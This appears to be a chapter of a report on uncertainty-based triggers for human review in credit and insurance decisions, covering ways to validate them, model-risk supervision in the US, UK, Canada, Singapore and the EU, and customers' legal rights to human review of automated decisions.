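A lender can also shrink the queue without changing the limit. For example, it could make each ensemble member an average of many models and present this as a technical improvement. That change made Cooper and colleagues' system abstain less. Excluding some cases can also shrink the queue. U.S. Bank's software raised no new alert on an account that had already produced one in the past 90 days, however suspicious the new activity was. After any new version, the lender should run the old and new rules on the same cases and have someone check a sample of those that only the old rule flags.

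### When nobody knows the outcome

Auditors can check documents and policy compliance for any application, but repayment is observed only for approved loans, which weakens any test based on it. This selective labels problem is worst among flagged cases, because reviewers decline more of those. The table uses invented figures and counts a decision as wrong if the applicant was approved and defaulted, or was declined but would have repaid.

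| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Approved | 600 | 8,500 |
| Defaults among approved loans | 48 | 255 |
| Declined, so outcome unknown | 400 | 500 |
| Lowest possible share of wrong outcomes | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| Highest possible share of wrong outcomes | 44.8% | 8.4% |

The lowest figures assume that every declined applicant would have defaulted, and the highest assume that all of them would have repaid. Because the two ranges overlap, repayment data alone can't prove that the flagged cases contained more mistakes. Reject inference narrows the ranges only by adding assumptions. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) cites Crook and Banasik's 2004 study of consumer credit, which found that the usual assumption held only under narrow conditions.

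In a blind second review, another underwriter decides the same case without seeing the first decision. This can reveal carelessness, missed documents and inconsistent standards, and it works as well for declined applicants as for approved ones. It can't show who would have repaid. If both underwriters distrust seasonal income, they will both decline a beekeeper, and the lender will count their agreement as a success even if the beekeeper would have repaid.

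Some underwriters are more lenient than others, and *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses these differences, which can supply some of the missing outcomes. If the lender assigns cases at random, and one underwriter approves 60% of them while another approves 45%, the first underwriter's additional loans show how well applicants tend to repay when the second would have declined them. The method reveals little about applicants whom every underwriter declines. The paper tested it partly on 10,459 approved home loans, with some outcomes hidden to imitate refusals.

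Approving a small random sample is the only one of these methods that lets the lender observe repayment among people whom everyone would have declined. Suppose the lender approves 100 of the 400 declined applicants in the flagged column, chosen at random, and 20 of them default. The default rate for all 400 is probably between 13% and 29%, which is above the 10% cutoff, so the refusals were right on average, even though 80 of the 100 borrowers repaid. The experiment costs the lender about £30,000, since it earns £24,000 on the good loans and loses £54,000 on the defaults.

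With 12 defaults instead of 20, the range would be roughly 7% to 20%, and the lender would not know whether its refusals made sense. A hundred loans are also too few to judge one type of borrower or one underwriter. The lender can't responsibly include people who clearly can't afford the payments, so it learns nothing about them. It also has to wait a year or more for the results. Randomised approvals are most useful close to the cutoff, where each loan costs least and the lender is least sure of its decision.

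### What an insurer's event log revealed

*AI-Enhanced Business Process Automation* (Khayatbashi, Sjölind and colleagues, 2025) studied people and AI doing the same task at If P&C, a Nordic insurer. It used process mining, which reconstructs the path of each case from timestamped event logs. The task was to find claims containing certain parts that need special treatment, which the paper doesn't name for confidentiality. Claims handlers kept looking for these parts as before, while a language model scanned the same claims. Specialist investigators then chose which flagged claims to pursue.

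The log for one line of business contained 3,743 claims over five months. Handlers flagged 68 of them and the AI flagged 1,034. Investigators opened only 26 cases, of which both had flagged 18, the AI alone 5 and the handlers alone 3. The company had too few investigators to keep up, so the AI had moved the bottleneck from finding claims to investigate to investigating them. A dashboard that counted only flags would have shown a fifteenfold improvement without showing how few of the flagged claims were investigated.

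Investigators had opened some cases before the AI scanned them, so the AI's later flag could not have prompted the investigation. The software had also recorded a few predictions more than once after messages timed out, which would have inflated a simple count. The researchers kept only the latest note on each claim from before the scan, because they couldn't tell from the log format which older notes were out of date. An auditor of a review trigger should expect similar problems and check that each flag came before the review it supposedly caused.

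Nobody could tell from the log whether the AI's flags were right. The company's analysis had found that handlers catch 70% of these claims. If that rate held here, their 68 flags would imply about 97 such claims in total, and most of the AI's 1,034 flags would be false. The company's experts instead considered the AI's figure realistic, which would mean handlers were missing nearly all such claims. Investigators had examined about 2% of the AI's flags, chosen by business criteria instead of at random. Checking a random 100 of the remaining flags would probably have shown which view was closer to the truth.

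## Model-risk supervision of banks and insurers

Bank and insurance supervisors also inspect how firms control their models, so a lender may have to explain its review trigger to an examiner as well as to its own auditor. The supervisors discussed below expect firms to manage model risk, the possibility of loss or other harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. None of them requires a firm to send a case to a person because a model is uncertain about it. A review trigger can reduce model risk, but it can also increase it if the firm relies on a signal that doesn't work to automate more decisions.

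### A control that is also a model

Supervisors in different countries expect much the same routine. A firm keeps an inventory of its models and decides which ones matter most. It checks each important model before using it and monitors it afterwards, and people who didn't build the model must be able to challenge it. An uncertainty trigger for human review is a control on the credit model, but its signal is also a model output, so the firm has to check that too.

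The lender in the earlier specification calculates its signal from five models' PDs, so retraining any of the models changes who gets a review even if the £80 limit stays the same. The inventory should therefore list the trigger as well as the models, and record that the trigger depends on them.

According to the Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance, US bank supervisors judge how material a model is by its purpose and its exposure, such as the size of the portfolio it affects. A trigger's exposure is larger for the loans it does not send to underwriters than for those it does, because no person reviews them. If a lender receives 10,000 applications for £5,000 each and reviews 1,000 of them, the model alone decides the other 9,000, worth £45 million. A lender that would not have automated those decisions without a trigger should treat the trigger and the credit model as equally material.

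A bank validates a credit model by checking whether its estimated default probabilities rank borrowers correctly and match observed default rates, and it validates the uncertainty signal by checking whether mistakes are more common when the signal is high. Both checks are difficult for a new product. A lender that has just started making student loans has no defaults to use for either check, and the US agencies suggest that a bank in this position limit the model's use or monitor it more closely. The lender could have underwriters review every student's application at first and automate more as repayments come in. Sending them only the applications with high uncertainty from the start would be a weaker safeguard, because the signal is as untested on students as the model is.

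Monitoring starts once the model is in use. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, described two kinds of monitoring report in *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a bulletin it has since withdrawn. Front-end reports cover who is applying, and back-end reports cover how their accounts turn out. For a human-review trigger, front-end reports would cover the review rate, the distribution of the uncertainty signal and the number of cases with a missing signal. Back-end reports would cover errors among flagged and unflagged cases. The OCC noted that a borrower's creditworthiness normally takes up to 18 to 24 months to become apparent, so a lender that waited for defaults before checking its trigger could run a broken one for two years.

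The same bulletin describes a model that can pass its checks even when a review trigger based on its scores fails. A score of 200 used to correspond to 60 good accounts for every bad one, and now corresponds to 30. The OCC considered the model a valid predictor of risk because it still ranks borrowers correctly. But a fixed review band now covers the wrong scores, because applicants near the cutoff are riskier than the lender thinks.

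The people who challenge a model need the right incentives. In 2011 guidance, which the FDIC adopted in 2017, the OCC and the Federal Reserve observed that people who use a model are less likely to question a result that benefits them. A sales manager whose loans now go through in seconds won't complain that the trigger flags too few, while an underwriter with a long queue may well complain that it flags too many. If the lender listened only to its staff, the level of uncertainty needed to trigger a review would probably drift upwards. The 2026 guidance still calls for independent experts with enough standing to force changes, though its test of a validation is rigour rather than where the validators sit in the organisation.

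### Testing the signal against the rule it replaced

Benchmarking compares a model with another model or source of data. The most useful benchmark for a trigger is the rule it replaced, which at most lenders is a band of scores around the cutoff. Few of the studies described earlier make this comparison, but a bank can make it with its own files.

Suppose a validator applies both rules to the same 10,000 applications and sets each to flag 1,000. Checkers then look for errors such as a misread income, without knowing which rule flagged each file. The results below are invented.

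| Flagged by | Applications | Checked | With an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rules | 700 | 700 | 126 (18%) |
| Disagreement only | 300 | 300 | 45 (15%) |
| Score band only | 300 | 300 | 30 (10%) |
| Neither | 8,700 | 300 | 6 (2%) |

The disagreement trigger finds 171 errors and the score band finds 156. Most of these are in the 700 applications that both rules flag, so the validator should compare the applications that only one rule flags, where the error rate is 15% for the disagreement trigger and 10% for the score band. With only 300 files in each group, the true difference could be anywhere from about zero to 10 percentage points. If correcting an error saves £500 on average, the 15 extra errors are worth £7,500 per 10,000 applications, which may not cover the cost of running and validating four additional models. Both rules miss the errors in the last row, about 174 in total (2%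 of 8,700 applications).

Banks were comparing models long before anyone proposed disagreement between them as a trigger for human review. Under the 2011 guidance, discrepancies between a model and its benchmark "should trigger investigation" into their causes. The guidance also states that a discrepancy doesn't necessarily mean the model is wrong, since the benchmark is only another prediction, and that a close match shouldn't give a bank too much comfort. An ensemble trigger applies the same reasoning to a single applicant.

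However, the benchmark should be independent of the model, and ensemble members trained on the same lender's past loans are not. Under the 2026 guidance, banks should consider the combined risk from models that share data, assumptions or methods, because one fault can affect them all. On that principle, a validator could ask for at least one comparison with a model built on other data.

### The US guidance of April 2026

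On 17 April 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC replaced their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2. They expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although a smaller bank with many complex models may also need it. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor control of models leads a bank to break the law or engage in unsafe or unsound practices.

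The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic, purely rule-based processes, and generative and agentic AI. It could therefore cover only part of a lending system. The agencies do not discuss review triggers, so the table gives a likely reading of the guidance.

| Part of the system | Likely position |
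|---|---|
| Decision trees or regressions that estimate the PD | Covered |
| Disagreement signal calculated from their PDs | Covered, on the better reading |
| Rule that sends a case to review at £80 or more | Not a model in itself, but hard to validate apart from the signal |
| Rule that a person must review every loan above £50,000 | Not covered |
| Language model that reads bank statements | Not covered |

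The second row is open to argument, because the standard deviation of five PDs is simple arithmetic. But the lender's reliance on it rests on the statistical theory that models trained on different samples will disagree where data are thin, and that theory can fail. A bank that left the signal out of its inventory because the arithmetic is simple would exempt the part of the system it has tested least.

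The agencies also narrowed their definition of model risk to adverse financial consequences. The 2011 definition covered adverse consequences in general, although the examples were all harms to the bank. If a lender wrongly refuses a good borrower, the £300 of profit it gives up clearly counts. The borrower's own loss counts only if it costs the bank something, such as through a complaint or a lawsuit. A bank could therefore follow the guidance while basing its review limit only on its own costs, but it would review fewer refusals than if it also counted applicants' losses.

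Validation still includes outcomes analysis, which compares a model's predictions with what happened, but a review trigger complicates the comparison. Suppose a model correctly gives 1,000 applicants an average default probability of 8%. The trigger flags 200 of them, and underwriters decline 50 whose default rate would have been 20%. The other 950 produce 70 defaults, a rate of 7.4%, so the model seems to overstate risk. If the bank recalibrated the model to 7.4%, it would understate the risk of the next 1,000 applicants. The bank needs to know which loans went through review before it can interpret the results.

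In 1997, the OCC warned that two validated models could give unexpected results in combination. Some banks were selecting customers with two scores at once, and the OCC told them to analyse the scores jointly. A bank with a validated credit model and a validated uncertainty signal should likewise test the two together.

### Overrides and uncertainty in the older guidance

SR 26-2 mentions neither overrides nor human review of individual cases. Both older texts dealt with overrides, and the agencies withdrew them together. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the new guidance, also rescinded the 1997 bulletin on credit scoring.

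| Subject | OCC, 1997 | Agencies, 2011 | Agencies, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | Sort by type, cap the rate, track results | Record reasons, track results, revise the model if overrides are frequent or consistently better | No mention |
| Uncertainty in outputs | No separate treatment | Show a range, rely less on the output or add other models | Explain limitations and add other analysis |
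| Comparing models | Analyse two scores jointly | Investigate discrepancies | One way to assess a model's soundness |
| Human judgement | Validate it alongside the model | Test it where a model relies on it | Test it where a model's design relies on it |

The OCC's 1997 bulletin sorted overrides into three types. A policy override follows a special rule of the bank's, an informational override is based on facts the model didn't have, and an intuitive override is based on what the OCC called "gut feeling". These types are still useful for judging a trigger. Suppose underwriters override 150 of 1,000 flagged decisions, 90 because of new information, 20 because of policy and 40 by intuition. The trigger is meant to catch cases like the 90. The bank could have handled the 20 with a fixed rule, without an uncertainty signal. The 40 need the closest check against later repayments, because the underwriters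 had the same facts as the model.

The OCC also told banks to set a maximum override rate, which needs care when a trigger selects the cases for review. In this example, the override rate is 15% among reviewed applications and 1.5% among all 10,000. A 5% cap on reviewed applications would force underwriters to accept 100 decisions they would otherwise change, while the same cap on all applications would have no effect. Neither cap is much use, and the bank would do better to track how each type of override performs.

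In 2011, the agencies treated a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved results, as a sign that the model needed work. When a trigger selects the cases for review, overrides that improve results may instead mean that the arrangement is working, because the bank sends underwriters the cases where they can learn something. The older advice still applies when the overrides have a common cause. If 60 of the 90 informational overrides came from bank statements that confirmed a seasonal income, the bank should consider asking every seasonal worker for statements and giving the model that information.

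The 2011 guidance was also more specific about uncertainty, describing a range of outputs as "a useful way to signal model uncertainty" and avoid false precision. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), a letter that sent the guidance to banks in its district, lists ways to respond to uncertainty. A bank can adjust the output conservatively, give it less weight, or use the model only alongside other models or approaches. If it lacks the data to validate a model properly, it can restrict the model's use or add other controls. The list doesn't mention sending uncertain cases to an underwriter, though this would fit well with the other responses.

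A conservative adjustment costs less than a review but can turn away profitable loans. Suppose five models give an applicant PDs of 3%, 4%, 4%, 5% and 14%. Her average PD is 6%, which is below the lender's 10% cutoff, and at that PD the lender expects to earn £120 on the loan. If it used the highest PD to be safe, it would decline her and learn nothing about which estimate was right. The agencies warned that an extreme value from a badly estimated distribution may not be conservative. If all five models lack data on people like her, even 14% could be too low.

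Banks may still follow the withdrawn advice on tracking overrides, since doing so is consistent with SR 26-2. Banks that use a review trigger should follow it.

### Generative AI, agents and the state examiners

SR 26-2 offers little guidance to a bank that uses a language model to read bank statements or an agent to investigate payments. The agencies wrote only that the bank's own risk management should determine the controls. In April they said they planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". It is unclear whether they had done so by early December.

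The OCC (2026) has since given its examiners a framework for these systems, published on 4 November. It calls them "Super Intelligence", the term a recent executive order uses in place of "artificial intelligence". The framework covers credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and other uses, and the OCC suggests stricter controls where a failure would do more harm. Technical sophistication matters less, so a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

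Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the framework's two kinds of human control. A human in the loop approves an output or action before it takes effect, while a human on the loop monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to step in. A review trigger puts a person in the loop only for flagged cases. If a bank flags 1,000 of 10,000 payments, it still needs someone on the loop who would notice a rise in errors among the other 9,000 and could stop the system that day.

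According to Morrison Foerster, the amount of human involvement may depend on factors such as the possible consequences, the system's autonomy, the number of cases and whether the bank can reverse the action. The firm's summary doesn't list a model's uncertainty about a particular case. A bank could use the consequences to set the review limit for each type of decision, with a lower limit for irreversible payments, and use uncertainty to choose cases within each type. Banks may also document when human review is needed and set escalation thresholds that account for rare but harmful failures as well as average performance. The framework creates no requirements for banks, but an examiner may ask about these practices.

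State supervisors have taken a similar course. In September, their umbrella group published a playbook with questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use when they inspect a bank's AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Many of these have well under $30 billion in assets, so the playbook may matter more to them than SR 26-2 does. A small bank is also more likely to buy its credit model from a vendor, and it should find out whether the vendor will supply the individual models' outputs as well as the final score. Without those outputs, the bank can't calculate disagreement between the models or check the vendor's own uncertainty signal.

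Anand, Seers and Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, reported in October that the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators were asking banks about their use of advanced AI, including whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. These questions are mainly about cyberattacks and agents that act unexpectedly, and a review trigger based on a model's uncertainty about a loan offers little protection against either.

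### Britain, Canada and Singapore

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority set out five principles for banks in its supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. The fifth, on models that perform badly, covers restricting a model's use, escalating exceptions, and adjusting a model's output where the model doesn't adequately reflect risks and uncertainties. The authority counts overrides as adjustments and expects firms to have them independently reviewed. The principle seems to have been written mainly for portfolio figures such as capital and loss provisions, so it applies less directly to an underwriter's decision on one loan. A bank could still use it to justify a rule that allows automatic decisions only when the model's uncertainty signal is low.

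Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published its final Guideline E-23 in September 2025, to take effect in May 2027. It applies to insurers as well as banks and explicitly includes AI and machine learning, so it is broader than SR 26-2. Institutions must rate the risk of each model and match their controls to the rating. The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines for all financial institutions in November 2025 that call for an inventory of AI uses, an assessment of how much each one matters, and controls that include human oversight. Under both documents, as under the British principles, firms choose which cases to review.

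*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, doubted that human review deserved so much weight and considered it more important for firms to retain overall accountability. The car-loan trial and the other evidence on reviewers give good reason to doubt that simply adding a person will improve decisions. But an accountable executive still needs some way to learn where the model fails. A trigger with measured error rates provides one, unlike a reviewer who approves everything.

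### Insurers

In the European Union, the main guidance on AI for insurers is EIOPA's *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* (2025), which is addressed to national supervisors and explains how existing insurance law applies to AI. EIOPA (2025) stated in its announcement that the Opinion sets no new requirements, so it does not create a duty to use an uncertainty trigger.

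The Opinion does not cover AI systems that the EU's AI Act prohibits or classes as high-risk. In insurance, the high-risk systems are those used to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. A system that prices car insurance or decides whether to pay a claim for a burst pipe would normally come under the Opinion. An insurer that uses one trigger design for both health underwriting and home claims could therefore have to justify it under two sets of rules.

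The Actuarial Association of Europe's *AAE Note on EIOPA's Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) lists six areas that the Opinion covers, including human oversight, record-keeping and accuracy. A trigger for human review is relevant to all three, but it can make an insurer's reported accuracy misleading. Suppose an insurer automates 70% of claims and gets 98% of those right, while its adjusters get 90% of the rest right. Overall accuracy is 95.6%. Reporting only the 98% would hide that customers with harder claims get worse decisions.

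The actuaries support the Opinion's principles but want a clearer line between AI and traditional statistics. The Opinion refers to European Commission guidelines under which linear and logistic regression are not AI. The actuaries ask for confirmation that generalised linear models, a related family that insurers have long used to set prices, are also excluded. The distinction could affect review triggers. If an insurer scores claims with a logistic regression and adds an ensemble of boosted trees to measure uncertainty, the ensemble may count as AI even though the scoring model does not. The safeguard could then, perversely, require more paperwork than the model it checks, though the difference may be small in practice because general insurance law on governance applies to both.

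The actuaries also argue that controls should depend on the effect on customers as well as the insurer's size, and that expectations about reproducing old results and storing data for years should be reasonable. The first point favours a stricter review limit for a refused claim than for a small delay in paying one. The second is harder to accept in full because, although photographs and documents are expensive to keep, an insurer that discards them can't check whether its trigger missed anything. After two years, which would be in the second half of 2027, EIOPA intends to look at how supervisors apply the Opinion.

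US insurance is regulated by the states, which coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In its model bulletin of December 2023, the NAIC asks insurers to have a written programme for governing AI, with controls that can vary with the possible harm to consumers and how much people take part in the final decision. The bulletin applies only in states that adopt it. The NAIC has since developed questionnaires that examiners can use to find out where an insurer uses AI, how it governs those systems and what data they rely on. An insurer with a review trigger should expect to explain to examiners how many decisions a person makes. If adjusters see only 10% of claims, for example, saying that the system has human oversight is true but omits that the other 90% are decided without them.

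### Principles and the complaint about guesswork

The main argument for broad principles is that detailed guidance can turn into a rulebook without anyone deciding that it should. According to the law firm Davis Polk, many saw the 2011 guidance as too prescriptive but unclear in important places, and examiners long treated it as if it had the force of law. A detailed rule about uncertainty would probably work less well over time. If supervisors had required banks to review every case on which fewer than 75% of an ensemble agreed, banks could have complied by averaging away the disagreement, which is what happened to it in the New York mortgage experiment. A minimum review rate would be no better, because it would make a bank with an excellent model spend its underwriters' time on safe applications.

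Critics complain that banks now have to work out too much for themselves. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* makes this point about AI, particularly agents. It cites Gallagher Re and MIT's finding that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies leave significant gaps in cover. A bank that guesses wrong about its controls may therefore lose money in lawsuits even if its supervisor never objects. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks must deal with these risks whether or not definitive guidance arrives.

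Opinions differ on who should fill the gap. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026) argues that examiners already have some of the tools they need. State attorneys general want Congress to act. In *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, Pape (2026) contrasts this with the position of the federal agencies, which spent the year keeping agentic AI outside their guidance.

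For review triggers, the critics are right about evidence but not about design. Supervisors can't reliably choose a signal or a limit for a bank, because the right ones depend on its models, costs and reviewers. They could still ask every bank that relies on a trigger for the error rate in a random sample of unflagged cases, a comparison with a score band that sends the same share of cases to review, and the outcomes of overrides. A bank with a good trigger will already have these figures, since it can't know whether the trigger works without them. If they are missing, an examiner can ask why under existing rules.

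## Rights to human review and duties to keep records

Supervisors let firms choose which cases their staff review, but some laws also let customers request human review of an automated refusal. A customer can do so even if the models' uncertainty was too low for the lender's trigger to send her application to an underwriter. In the earlier example of 10,000 applications, underwriters declined 400 of the flagged applicants and the system automatically declined another 500. Those 500 have the strongest legal claim to human review, even though their uncertainty signals were low.

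A right to human review lets applicants challenge errors that an uncertainty trigger misses, such as a stranger's unpaid debt on a credit report that every model uses. The applicant can spot the mistake as soon as she learns why the lender refused her.

### Automatic refusals under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A firm may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A national law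 that authorises automated decisions must provide similar safeguards.

These rights don't depend on how certain the model is. An applicant has the same rights whether all five models agree on a refusal or split three to two. A lender can't turn down a request for review because the uncertainty signal was below the lender's threshold.

A trigger affects which decisions fall under Article 22. If an underwriter properly reviews a flagged application before the decision, the decision is not solely automated. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, quotes guidelines from EU data protection authorities, which require human involvement that is "not a token review". The lender in the earlier specification gives underwriters two working days to review a flagged application and then applies the automatic decision. If no underwriter reviews the application in that time, the decision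 is solely automated, even though the trigger flagged it.

A lender with a review team will find the contract exception harder to rely on. If it can review 1,000 applications by hand, it has to explain why automation was necessary for the other 9,000. The number of applications and customers' wish for a quick answer are reasonable arguments, but they are weaker for the 500 refusals than for the 8,500 approvals. Consent is an alternative only if applicants have a real choice, such as applying through a branch.

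The lender could instead have an underwriter check every automatic refusal before sending it. At £40 per review, checking all 500 would cost £20,000. If the lender relied on an exception and a tenth of the 500 applicants asked for a review, the cost would be £2,000. Checking every refusal protects people who would never think to ask, but underwriters who see hundreds of clear refusals in a row may start to confirm them without reading the files. Article 22 would still apply to those decisions because the reviews would be token.

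### The SCHUFA ruling on credit scores

*OQ v Land Hessen*, decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2023, concerned a German woman who was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

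The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. The Court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have no way to get an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the bank generally couldn't. The Court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition, so a firm can break it even if no customer objects.

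Under the ruling, an underwriter's signature may not be enough to show that a person, rather than an outside score, made a lending decision. If underwriters review 200 flagged applicants with low bureau scores and approve two, the score is probably playing the determining role that the Court described, and the bureau's calculation may need its own legal basis under Article 22. The ruling concerned a score from another company, so it doesn't directly decide what happens when a lender's staff follow its own model. But the rule against token reviews suggests a similar result, and the lender's log of overrides would be evidence of whether its reviews were token.

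People subject to these decisions can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In a February 2025 ruling described by Rijo, the same Court required firms to explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. A firm that claims a trade secret must submit the claim to the authority or court instead of refusing to answer. An Austrian court then gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

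### A wider right for borrowers

EU consumer credit law goes further than Article 22. Under *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), which EU countries had to apply from 20 November 2026, a consumer can request human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing, even if it isn't based "solely" on it. The directive covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000 but not mortgages, and borrowers use this right through national law.

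Human intervention here means that the consumer can get a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, express her own point of view, and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. If the lender refuses her application, it must tell her without delay and, where applicable, explain that the assessment used automated processing and how to contest it.

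An applicant can ask for a review even after an underwriter has reviewed her file, because the model's PD was part of the assessment. In the example, this raises the number of declined applicants who could ask from 500 to 900. The directive doesn't require a different underwriter for the second review, but using the same one would make that review less useful. The lender also needs to keep some review time free for these requests, which its trigger can't predict. It should record the results of these reviews separately, since applicants who ask are more likely than average to know of an error.

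### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act regulates the system as well as the individual decision. Its strictest rules for financial firms apply to "high-risk" uses, which include assessing individuals' creditworthiness and, in life and health insurance, assessing risk and setting prices. The Act exempts systems used to detect financial fraud, but this exemption doesn't extend to the GDPR.

| Use | High-risk under the AI Act? | Could GDPR Article 22 apply if no person takes part? |
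|---|---|---|
| Personal loan decision | Yes | Yes |
| Loan to a limited company | No | Usually not, because the decision is about a company |
| Freezing an account for suspected fraud | No | Yes, if the effect on the customer is significant |
| Life or health insurance pricing | Yes | Yes, with stricter rules for health data |
| Home insurance claim | Normally not | Yes, for example if the insurer refuses to pay |

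Under Article 22, an insurer can use health data in a solely automated decision only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest laid down in law. An insurer without either needs a person involved in every decision that uses health data, so a trigger that selects 10% of these decisions for review would not be enough.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules for the uses in the table from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the rules will apply to systems on the market before the new date only if they are substantially modified afterwards.

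A new trigger could count as a substantial modification. The amended Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. Suppose a model has only advised underwriters, and the lender adds a trigger that lets the model decide 90% of cases alone. That looks much more like a change of purpose than moving a review limit from £80 to £90 under a rule the lender wrote in advance.

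### Duties that bear on a trigger

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. A lender that builds a credit model for its own use is both.

| Duty | Who has it | Consequence for a review trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic logging | Provider | The system must be able to record events that help to identify risks and monitor its operation |
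| Accuracy information | Provider | The instructions must give the expected accuracy and known circumstances that could affect it |
| Design for human oversight | Provider | Overseers must be able to interpret outputs, override them and stop the system, and be aware of automation bias |
| Competent overseers | Deployer | Reviewers need training, authority and support |
| Keeping logs | Both | At least six months in general, with a separate provision for financial institutions |
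| Informing people | Deployer | The lender must tell all applicants that it uses the system, whether or not it flags them |
| Fundamental rights assessment | Deployers in credit and in life and health insurance | The firm must describe its human oversight before first use |

No article requires an uncertainty signal or a minimum review rate. A trigger is one way to organise oversight, and its value as evidence depends on the details. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that "an organizational chart is not an oversight control" and recommends evidence of who the named reviewer is, what authority that person has, what triggers an intervention, where the case goes next and what happened. The written specification and decision log described earlier would supply most of this evidence.

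A vendor can meet the accuracy duty without giving a lender the information it needs. An overall figure, such as 94% accuracy, doesn't show whether the errors are among the cases the lender's trigger would flag for human review. A lender that buys a model with an uncertainty signal should ask for error rates above and below several possible thresholds for the signal, measured on cases like its own.

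### Combining the Act with financial record rules

The AI Act adjusts two of these duties for firms already subject to EU financial governance rules. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer of this kind fulfils its duty to monitor the system by complying with those rules. It must keep the system's logs as part of the records that financial law already requires. The Future of Life Institute's copy of Article 19 contains the same rule on logs for providers.

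Under these provisions, banks don't need a second filing system, but they must still keep logs, appoint competent overseers and inform customers. The general rule sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs, while the provision for financial institutions refers to their existing documentation without giving a period. A bank should therefore find the period in the financial law that applies to it and treat six months as the shortest it could justify.

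Keeping records for six months may not be enough to answer requests for an explanation, since an applicant who is refused in January might ask for one in September. The consumer credit directive separately requires lenders to document and maintain their assessment procedures and the information they used about the borrower's finances. A review trigger that decides who gets a closer assessment would reasonably count as part of the procedure.

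The GDPR, however, bars a firm from keeping identifiable data for longer than its purpose requires. The lender should set a retention period for each purpose, such as answering complaints or measuring defaults, and delete what it no longer needs. The deployer's duty to keep logs covers only those under its control, so the lender must also check who holds them and, if a vendor runs the models, should require access to the logs in the contract.

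### The UK test of meaningful involvement

The UK relaxed its restrictions on automated decisions on 5 February 2026, when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A lender no longer has to show that an automated decision is necessary for a contract, unless the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. The lender must still tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

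A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance of 31 March, explains the test. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision before it takes effect;
- consider the relevant data;
- understand the system's logic and limits;
- have the authority to change the result.

The firm should also keep a record of how the reviewer took part.

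The draft is particularly relevant to triggers because, under it, ad hoc spot checks do not make a whole process human. Cases that nobody checks have no meaningful human involvement, so a lender that reviews 1,000 of 10,000 applications must treat the other 9,000 as solely automated, even if it chose the 1,000 well. Designing the models or approving the review limit doesn't count as meaningful involvement either, because that work comes before any individual decision.

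A solely automated decision remains so even if a person reviews it later. The ICO gives the example of a bank that sets credit limits automatically and involves a person only if the customer challenges the result. Freezing an account because of suspected fraud can also be a significant decision, so a fraud team needs to give customers a way to reach a person whether the model's confidence in the alert was high or low.

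Some automatic outcomes fall outside these rules because the system doesn't evaluate anyone. The draft's example is a shop that decides in advance which payment cards to accept. A lender's rule against loans above £10,000 is similar. A cutoff at a PD of 10% is different, even though a person chose the number, because the model has to assess the applicant before the cutoff can apply.

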